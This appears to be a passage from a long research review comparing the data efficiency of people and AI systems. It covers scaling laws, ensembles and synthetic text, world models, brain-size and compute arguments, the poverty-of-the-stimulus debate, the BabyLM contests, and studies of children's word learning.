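EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a neural network that learns by reinforcement with little built-in knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Zelda, where the player has to fetch a key while avoiding monsters, people and EMPA finished every level within 500 steps. DDQN needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

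The gap is so wide partly because EMPA has little left to learn. With ten kinds of object, its language can describe about 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. Picking out one of them takes only about 125 bits, which a few hundred informative moves could plausibly supply. DDQN has to learn the weights of a whole network, and it is still acting more or less at random when people have finished.

EMPA needed curiosity and planning aids as well as knowledge about objects. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its curiosity with random exploration, it failed badly on games where the player must do several things in the right order before getting any reward. Without its planning aids, it could not win a single level of some games. The curiosity result supports Marblestone's view that innate drives can save much experience, at least where rewards are rare.

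EMPA is the strongest demonstration of how much data built-in structure can save, but its structure matched the test games very closely. The games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses to form its hypotheses, so the correct rules were nearly always among its options. It also receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize objects visually. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely. They also don't claim that people are born with all this knowledge, since the adults in the experiment had a lifetime of experience with objects, and many had presumably played video games before.

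### Acquiring structure through practice

Meta-learning can give a network useful inductive bias without anyone building it in. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate this with a series of small sorting tasks in which the categories always depend on shape, not colour. A network trained to do well across the series will tend to sort by shape when it meets a new category. If the tasks had depended on colour, the same network would have acquired a bias towards colour. In one common method, only the network's starting weights carry over from the practice tasks. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes these weights as a learned prior, meaning expectations in place before the new data arrive.

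McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), used this method to transfer the bias of a symbolic program into an ordinary network. The program, by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. It is biased toward rules with short descriptions and can often find the right one from ten or fewer examples. But its search takes up to seven days for one formal language, so it is too slow to learn English.

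McCoy and Griffiths wrote a similar set of rule-building parts and used it to generate 25,000 practice languages, most of them simple. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on a few strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained the same way would have done better.

The resulting network was nearly as efficient as the symbolic program on 56 languages it had not practised, and learned each one in at most two and a half minutes. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. The first network had practised on roughly 28 million strings, so it did not learn from less data overall. But all of those strings came from a 21-kilobyte program file, far smaller than the roughly 75 megabytes of human DNA that selection seems to preserve.

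The benefit for English was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The practised network scored 19.67 and the standard one 19.75. Halving the training text raised the scores to 22.7 and 23.4. Judging by how much the standard network gained from the second half of the text, the practice was worth about 13% more data with half the text and 2% with all of it. The practised network handled some things better, such as long chains of phrases like "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". But *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a published comment on the work, seems right that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English.

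*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the network's success on formal languages. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to memorise the examples and did worse on new strings, whereas a learner with a true preference for simple rules should keep the right one. They also objected that the original test considered only the 25 most common strings in each language.

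They tested the network on strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, it correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As, and failed on everything longer. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct only up to 45 As. Yang and Piantadosi's program finds the exact rule and can apply it at any length. The tenfold saving therefore holds for learning a language's common strings, but the network did not gain the symbolic program's ability to find an exact rule.

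The practice may instead have given the network mechanisms it could reuse. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that practice on complicated languages helped as much as practice on simple ones. If the network had been learning a preference for simplicity, the simple languages should have helped more. Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on 5,000, provided the language required a reusable mechanism, such as counting.

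The benefit disappeared when Goodale and colleagues switched to a type of network that has trouble forming counters. McCoy and Griffiths had also found that their method worked less well on transformers. Practice can evidently give a network structure that nobody built into it, but the network's original design still limits which structure it can acquire.

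## How far extra compute can replace data

Built-in structure saves data only when engineers know which structure fits the task. When they don't, they can use more compute on the same data. This also saves some data, but the savings measured so far are much smaller than the gap in data efficiency between people and language models.

### What an infinitely large model would save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law to the results of more than 400 training runs, and used it to design a language model called Chinchilla:

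L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E is its lower limit, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. A, B, α and β are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in 2024 as about 0.35 and 0.37.

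Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, its loss comes to 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08. The terms simply add up, so a larger model can remove the first 0.08 but can't touch the second. This limits how much data a bigger model can save:

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
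2. At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. The saving is therefore D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

An infinitely large model could match the loss of a compute-optimal model with 8.5 times less data under the original Chinchilla scaling exponents, or about 7 times less under the re-estimated ones. An infinitely large Chinchilla would still need about 200 billion tokens to match the real model's loss.

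Patel uses this calculation to argue that people are on a different scaling curve. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he rounds the saving to tenfold and adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. He is right that the saving is finite whatever the constants are, but its size depends on them. If α were 0.1, the saving would be almost 120-fold.

The calculation also assumes that the model is the best size for its training budget, but developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), leading models may be trained on up to 100 times as much data as is optimal for their size. An infinitely large model could match such a model with 140 to 180 times less data, though much of that saving would come from undoing the decision to keep the model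 small. It is hard to say whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best size for its training budget, because it trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio, but about 670 for each parameter it uses at a time.

Even a 180-fold saving is small next to the gap in words, which is 63,000-fold for a well-read adult and larger for everyone else. But the formula was fitted to one way of training, in which a single network reads each piece of text about once, so it doesn't set a limit for other methods. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, and other changes to the method can save more.

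### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with limited data and unlimited compute. They asked because the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person in a talkative home hears by the age of twenty.

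The usual methods, making more passes over the training text and adding parameters, soon stopped helping. The network began to memorise that text and did worse on new text. For example, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every connection slightly at each training step, so a connection stays strong only if training on the data keeps reinforcing it. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the two largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this change, loss always fell as models grew, following the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The curve's asymptote, 3.43, is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach.

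They then tried ensembles, in which several networks start from different random weights, train separately and average their predictions. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the one predicted for a single infinitely large network. One explanation is that text contains many overlapping clues, and each network happens to learn different ones. Ensembles did better still when each network trained for twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay, even though each network then memorised more.

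| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, best single model | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 | |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

Every row below the first is an extrapolation, and the last row depends on two. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues built had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, and it cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. When they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the curves for the different methods fell at almost the same rate, so extra compute lowered the curve but made it hardly any steeper. If that continues, the reduction will stay at about fivefold however much text there is.

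The final model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained one small network on a mixture of that text and the original. The small network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, when a single network generated training text for a new network of the same design, the new network did better than the first.

They also report a 17.5-fold data saving on mathematics, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a model trained on 73 billion. This saving is less impressive than it looks. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from earlier work, and improving one of them, the batch size, accounted for about 40% of the ensemble's gain over the usual method at 4 billion tokens. All of these models also started from a version of Llama already pretrained on a huge amount of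 text.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same problem into a public contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The contest began in February with a single network that had a loss of 3.402. By March, an ensemble of ten networks with 18 billion parameters in total did as well as Q Labs would expect from an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. By late April, the record had fallen to 3.001.

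In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (June 2026) reported a loss of 2.987, which they equate to a 12.9-fold saving. They collect many models from each training run instead of starting every one from scratch. The training program repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network's connections. Raising the rate pushes the network away from its current solution. Lowering it lets the network settle into another, and the program then saves a copy. Each copy trains partly to match the previous one's predictions. Finally, the program decides how much weight to give each copy by testing them on text none of them trained on.

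Mandal and colleagues estimated an average saving of 16-fold across three sets of school-science and common-sense questions. The estimate is rough because the method scored less than two percentage points above the ordinary ensemble, and each test has a margin of error of about one point.

Saving data this way takes far more compute. The April record cut the data needed about 12-fold, but it took 68 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 30,000 times the compute of one ordinary pass over the text. Returns also diminished. When Mandal and colleagues went from 256 passes to 960, the saving rose only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. If a 12.9-fold saving also held for the largest models, which nobody has tested, the gap between them and a well-read adult would shrink from 63,000-fold to about 5,000-fold.

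### Synthetic text

A model can also use its training text to generate more. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a 2025 method by Zitong Yang and colleagues, finds pairs of documents on related subjects and trains a model to write one when given the other, which requires it to infer what the two have in common. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and these are added to the training data. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much real text. A separate model found the pairs, so not all of the information came from the original collection.

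Networks can also practice on material that isn't language. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a network on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a simple rule, before training it on text. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, the network learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and reached up to 6% lower perplexity. An extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. This method saves compute as well as data, but the saving is small.

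### Why OpenAI's loss curve doesn't settle the question

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing that the loss of its models had begun to fall much faster. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss to track AI progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training.

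The curve shows loss by release date, not by amount of training data, so a lower loss could mean that a model learned more from each token, or that it was larger or had more or better text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggests an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had trouble enlarging its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Some of the change might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, though he doubts that the overall shape is an artifact.

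Better training text can greatly improve a model without making it a better learner. Patel and Han showed this by training small models with different combinations of each year's best public training method and best public text from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are savings in compute, so they don't measure data efficiency either.

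Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The OpenAI figures are strong evidence that pretraining is improving quickly. To show that models are learning from less data, OpenAI would also have to publish how many tokens each model was trained on.

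### Practising in a learned world

Model-based reinforcement learning uses extra compute to reduce the amount of real experience a learner needs. The learner acts for a while, records what happens, and trains a network (the model) to predict the result and reward of each action. It can then practise using those predictions, trying thousands of actions for every one it takes in reality.

EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) is based on MuZero and also plans with its own predictions, but it searches only a few sampled actions at a time. It also reprocesses old experiences with its improved model to learn more from them.

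The usual test allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. Researchers convert the scores to a scale on which random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. Very high scores in a few games raised the mean, and the program beat the human tester in only 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
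|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program wins mainly at games that reward quick reactions and give points often, and loses at games where a player has to explore a large maze or do many things before scoring. Practice in a learned world can't help much with those games, because a learner that has never found a reward has no data for predicting one. People start with a good idea of what is worth trying. On nine of the games, the human tester beat every neural network in the comparison.

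Dreamer 4 (2025), by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, learned part of Minecraft without playing the actual game. It trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside that model. It found diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, though in only 0.7% of attempts. Earlier systems that imitated human players did worse with about 100 times as much data. With keyboard and mouse records for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with records for all of them.

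Whether imagined practice counts as data depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a robotics company that mainly wants fewer broken robots, imagined attempts barely count. If the goal is to explain how people learn so quickly, they should count, unless the brain does something similar. A person has little time to rehearse thousands of imagined games for each real one, at least consciously.

AI companies have made less use of learned worlds in training language models, partly because real attempts at programming problems are easy to run and check. Learned worlds are more useful where real attempts are slow or dangerous. Waymo and Tesla train their driving systems in learned simulations, but they have also collected far more driving experience than any person gets.

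### Whether the brain learns quickly because it is large

One possible reason is that the computer in a car is too small. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, about 3,000 times as many.

The same argument applies to people and language models generally. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. Evolution could enlarge the brain but could do little to increase how much a person experiences in a lifetime, so it should have produced a very large network that learns from little data. Engineers had plenty of text, but each added parameter made a model more expensive, so they built smaller networks and trained them on far more data. If this argument is right, people learn efficiently largely because their brains are large, and machines could match that efficiency with larger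 networks.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, which would make the brain 20 times larger. Under the Chinchilla law, if a model is already the best size for its compute budget, making it 20 times larger cuts the data it needs to reach the same performance by a factor of only about four.

A synapse may also be worth much more or less than one parameter. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex, which suggests that counting synapses understates the brain's size. But much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to what it computes. If the law holds, though, the argument fails however many parameters a synapse is worth, because even an infinitely large brain would reduce the data needed by only a factor of seven or eight.

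The law might not hold so far from the conditions under which it was fitted. Kim and colleagues used models with far more parameters than the data would normally justify, which is closer to the brain's situation, and their results are even less encouraging. By their curve, the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model was within 0.04 of an infinitely large model's.

Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that size could matter more with a different kind of training. He proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied, carefully filtered data with very high learning rates. Such a network would perform badly and memorise little for most of its training, then suddenly reach a solution that generalises as people do. This would explain why people remember so little of what they read but understand it well. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" and says that testing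 it would take models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, size would be necessary, but much of the gain would come from the new training method.

### Whether data efficiency will be cheap

Companies can often afford inefficient learning because, as Patel points out, they pay to train a model once and then use what it has learned in billions of sessions. It may matter more who else could build a capable system if someone found a way to learn from much less data.

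Byrnes thinks that a better algorithm has yet to be found, and that training it would take little compute as well as little data. He guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed would need only about one gaming graphics chip, even to train from scratch. He bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. He also points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one could, he says, the self-driving companies would have taken that route because it is much easier.

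Estimates of the brain's computation are too uncertain to show whether he is right. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would match what the brain does, and thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough. A gaming chip performs around 10¹⁴. At 10¹⁵ a second, a twenty-year-old's brain has performed about 6 × 10²³ operations, about a fifteenth as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain its model. On that estimate, people use less compute as well as less data, which favours Byrnes. But the twenty-year-old has also spent about 4,000 times as much computation on each word she has heard or read, if all of her brain's activity counts. So her brain may still need less data because it does more computation on each piece.

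Most known methods for saving data, such as ensembles, repeated passes and imagined practice, use more compute for each real example. The cellular automata are an exception, and so are the molecular networks in the previous section, whose built-in geometry saved both data and compute. As researchers use up such gains, further ones may require more compute. That is a reasonable expectation for improvements to current methods, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a kind of algorithm nobody has tried. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

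The answer matters for compute governance, the idea of controlling dangerous AI by monitoring or limiting large collections of chips. If learning from less data takes more compute, anyone training a very capable system will still need a large data centre, which governments can find. If Byrnes is right, governments would have to monitor every gaming computer. Even if training does require a large data centre, limits would work better on training than on use, because developers can compress what a large system has learned into a small one, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensemble.

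Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would still apply if a company found a way to train with less compute, because loss measures how well the model predicts. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could keep making its models more capable without crossing the limit. An agreement among companies also wouldn't bind someone training a model at home.

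## Children, animals and models trained on the same amount of data

The best methods for learning more from a fixed amount of text reduce the data needed about thirteenfold, which leaves most of the gap between people and language models unexplained. Another approach is to give a machine roughly the data that a child or young animal receives, then compare what each learns. In language, these experiments also test an older claim that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inborn help.

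### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky made this claim famous in the 1960s, and linguists call the argument for it the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out formally. In simpler terms, it runs:

1. By about age five, children reliably follow a certain rule of grammar.
2. The sentences they have heard fit other rules as well.
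3. A learner with no bias towards the right rule would often settle on a wrong one.
4. So children have a bias towards the right rule that they did not get from their input.
5. This bias is innate and specific to language.

The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the main clause's "is". Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry." Moving the main clause's "is" gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", which is correct. Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five ask a toy questions like this. The children made many mistakes, but they never made the mistake of moving the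 first "is".

The second premise relies on children rarely hearing the sentences that would decide between the rules. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimate that these make up less than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children. But a child who has heard 30 million words, at five words a sentence, has heard 6 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 6,000. She also hears indirect evidence, since many other sentences show that English groups words into phrases. Whether this evidence is enough to learn the rule depends on the learner.

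The last step is also uncertain. Even if children need a bias, it could be a general tendency to group things into larger units, which might help with vision and planning as much as with grammar.

### What a model can test

If a language model with no built-in grammar learns the question rule from text containing about as many words as a child hears, then that text and the model's biases are enough to learn the rule, and it need not be innate. This would not show that children learn the rule the same way, or that a learner with different biases could learn it.

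A single model that learns the rule without innate grammar is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. No number of failures can prove the claim, because some other general method might succeed on the same text, and because children also get tone of voice, things to look at and people who answer them.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range of estimates for what children hear by age five. About three-quarters of the text was conversation or film subtitles. One version of the text excluded the sentences that directly show which rule is right. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model was correct if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

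The test covered four kinds of rule. Besides questions, it covered "islands", parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical. It also covered reflexives, where "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong. The fourth rule limits when "want to" can be shortened to "wanna". English speakers can say "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

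| Rule | 10 million words, deciding sentences removed | 50 million words, deciding sentences removed | 100 million words, all sentences | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

The models did better than chance on all four rules after training on only 10 million words, and putting the deciding sentences back made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such rules.

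I am more cautious about two of the four results, "wanna" and questions, because of their own baseline, a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. With 10 million words, it scored 77% on "wanna", about as well as the transformer, and 61% on questions, better than the transformer. Such a program can't represent the general question rule, so a score slightly above half does not show that the transformer has learned it. The results for islands and reflexives are better evidence, because the transformer clearly beat the counting program on both with 50 million words.

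The models failed most clearly on the question rule. The score did not improve between 10 and 100 million words of training text, although GPT-2 reached 79% with far more text, and the much later GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test. A general learner can evidently acquire the rule from enough data, but these models could not learn it from the amount a child receives. Children learn the rule by about age four and a half, but Yang and colleagues warn that the scores are not directly comparable because the children took different tests.

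They then tried adding structure to a model trained on 10 million words. One version was first trained on strings of nested brackets. Another used sentence diagrams to guide which words it connected. A third focused on nearby words at first and gradually took in more distant ones, imitating a child's growing memory. These changes improved general grammar scores, but none helped consistently with the four rules. This counts against these three kinds of structure as an explanation for children's efficiency, but not against innate structure in general.

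### The BabyLM contests

Since 2023, researchers have competed in BabyLM, a yearly contest to train the best language model on 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth edition that adds Dutch and Chinese.

Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet by means a child could plausibly use. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) find that models from the second contest also learned a wide range of constructions, including some hard ones. However, in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) find that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any of the grammar tests. They think the results neither prove nor refute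 the poverty of the stimulus.

On BLiMP, a broad test that also uses pairs of sentences, the best model in their review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with close to 90% for people. Most of the learning therefore happened within the first 10 million words.

No 2026 entry had passed 86% by the spring. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores on the leaderboard in early May were 81% for English with 100 million words, and 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese with 50 million each. The models' knowledge of the world is much weaker than their grammar. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists three models trained on 10 million words that scored between 49% and 51% on choosing which of two situations makes sense, about the same as guessing.

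Changes to the training objective and the architecture have helped most. The winner of the 2024 contest, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. One of the 2025 winners also chose its blanks according to which words the model predicted least accurately. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model scored 58.3 on a set of language tasks, against 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words. With 100 million words, no entry beat GPT-BERT on these tasks. In 2024, models that made more passes over the text tended to score higher, but in 2025 extra compute did not reliably improve scores under either word limit.

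Entrants most often tried ordering the training text from easy to hard, by sentence length, range of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but none of these orders consistently improved results. Using a model's own errors to choose what it trains on has had more effect.

The word limits make these models look more like children than they are. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes over the text, so a model limited to 100 million words may process a billion, counting repeats. Some training text also comes from other models, including a third of the text used to train the 2024 GPT-BERT entry, which came from Cosmopedia and was written by a much larger language model.

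Bazin and colleagues also note that models learn about equally well from speech addressed to children and from Wikipedia. A model trained on 4.3 million words of speech addressed to children had the same BLiMP score as one trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, because a good model of a child should be sensitive to the speech that children hear. I find this less convincing, since children among the Tsimane of Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

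Differences between homes may not matter much for grammar either. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every model predicted speech from its own home better than speech from other homes, but 95% of the advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, such as names or household terms. Mixing text from more homes helped a model predict speech in general without clearly improving its grammar.

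### Whether children learn faster as they go

Frank compared how quickly children and language models improve as they receive more language, whereas grammar tests compare learners at a particular point. He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months from five datasets, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. Each child's parents had marked which words on a standard list the child could say, and had done so at least three times.

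Earlier researchers had pictured each word as a bucket and each time a child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" allows the drops to grow as the child gets older. A child's ability at age *t* is

ability = ξ + κ log(t / 18 months) + constant

where ξ is the child's efficiency and κ is how strongly ability grows with age. The chance of saying a word depends on this ability minus the word's difficulty, so the odds grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ.

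Suppose an 18-month-old has a 20% chance of saying a certain word, or odds of 1 to 4. At a steady rate of input, she will have heard a third more speech by the age of two. If κ is 1, her odds rise by a third and her chance becomes 25%. If κ is 10.6, her odds rise 21-fold and her chance becomes 84%.

Frank's estimates of κ in the five datasets were between 10.6 and 13.3, and in the fitted model 99.5% of children have a κ above 1. With κ at 10.6, an hour of speech at 24 months is worth about 16 times as much as one at 18 months.

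The best evidence for this acceleration is that children learn rare words surprisingly soon after common ones. If every hearing counted equally and two words were equally hard, a word heard a tenth as often would take ten times as long to learn. A child who first said the common word at 15 months would not say the rarer one until she was twelve and a half. When Frank removed acceleration from his model, it predicted that children would learn many early words only in adolescence.

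He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how the loss on each word fell during training. The exponents clustered around 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. To rule out an effect of repeated passes over the same text, he also trained 180 models on 18 amounts of data, from half a million words upwards, and again found no acceleration. Each doubling of the data cut the remaining reducible loss by about a fifth, regardless of how much data the model had already been trained on, whereas in children the equivalent share grew with experience.

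I would not take the gap between 1 and 10 at face value, because parents give yes-or-no answers while a model's loss falls gradually. A yes-or-no measure can rise steeply without any acceleration. Suppose every child starts saying a word after hearing it 40 times, with each hearing counting equally. When children have heard the word 30 times on average, about 5% will have reached 40 by chance, and when the average is 50, about 93% will have. That rise corresponds to an exponent of about 11 on Frank's scale. The early learning of rare words is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the size of the exponent.

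Frank stresses that his evidence comes from fitting statistical models, not from an experiment that changed what children heard. Parents' reports reflect how well a child can speak as well as which words she knows.

He suggests several explanations for the acceleration. One is maturation, since memory and processing speed improve a great deal in the first three years. Frank and Zettersten (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, show that word recognition keeps improving from infancy to age five and correlates closely with early vocabulary. A child who recognises the familiar words in a sentence sooner has more time to work out an unfamiliar one.

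Another explanation is that children learn how to learn. Once a child knows "cup", she can guess that "saucer" means the other thing on the table. Her conversations may also become richer as she grows. Frank doubts that gradually harder speech from parents explains much, because parents don't adjust it closely to the child's level and models don't benefit from text ordered from easy to hard.

### What replaying the day can add

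A study led by Uri Hasson of Princeton University, published in *Science* in 2026, produced a more childlike result with neural networks. The Russian news articles *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) and *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026) describe it. The researchers used home recordings of eight American children's first thousand days, with up to 6,600 hours per child. They turned transcripts of the speech into clean synthetic speech and trained a separate network on each child's data, day by day in the original order. Each network learned by predicting the next short piece of sound.

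The first network had learned no words by the equivalent of the child's second birthday. The researchers then had it replay a little of the recent material at the end of each simulated day, imitating what the brain may do during sleep. With replay, the networks learned the sounds of English in about a year and went on to recognise several thousand words. Кузнецова–Фантони reports that the networks' vocabularies grew at almost the same pace as the children's.

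Replay uses more compute on the same data, and the networks learned thousands of words with it but none without it. But they recognised words only as patterns of sound and did not learn what they meant. They also matched individual children partly because the researchers, according to Antipov, adjusted three settings for each child: the learning rate, the amount of replay and when the network began to memorise words in earnest. The result therefore doesn't show that networks would produce Frank's acceleration without those adjustments.

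### Learning through a child's camera

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match still frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the child's own video, it chose the right picture 62% of the time; guessing would score 25%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. On photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, the network trained on the child's video scored only 35%.

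A general learner can connect some common nouns with objects using about 1% of a young child's waking hours. But the lower score suggests that the network would often fail to recognise a cup in a stranger's kitchen, which a two-year-old can do.

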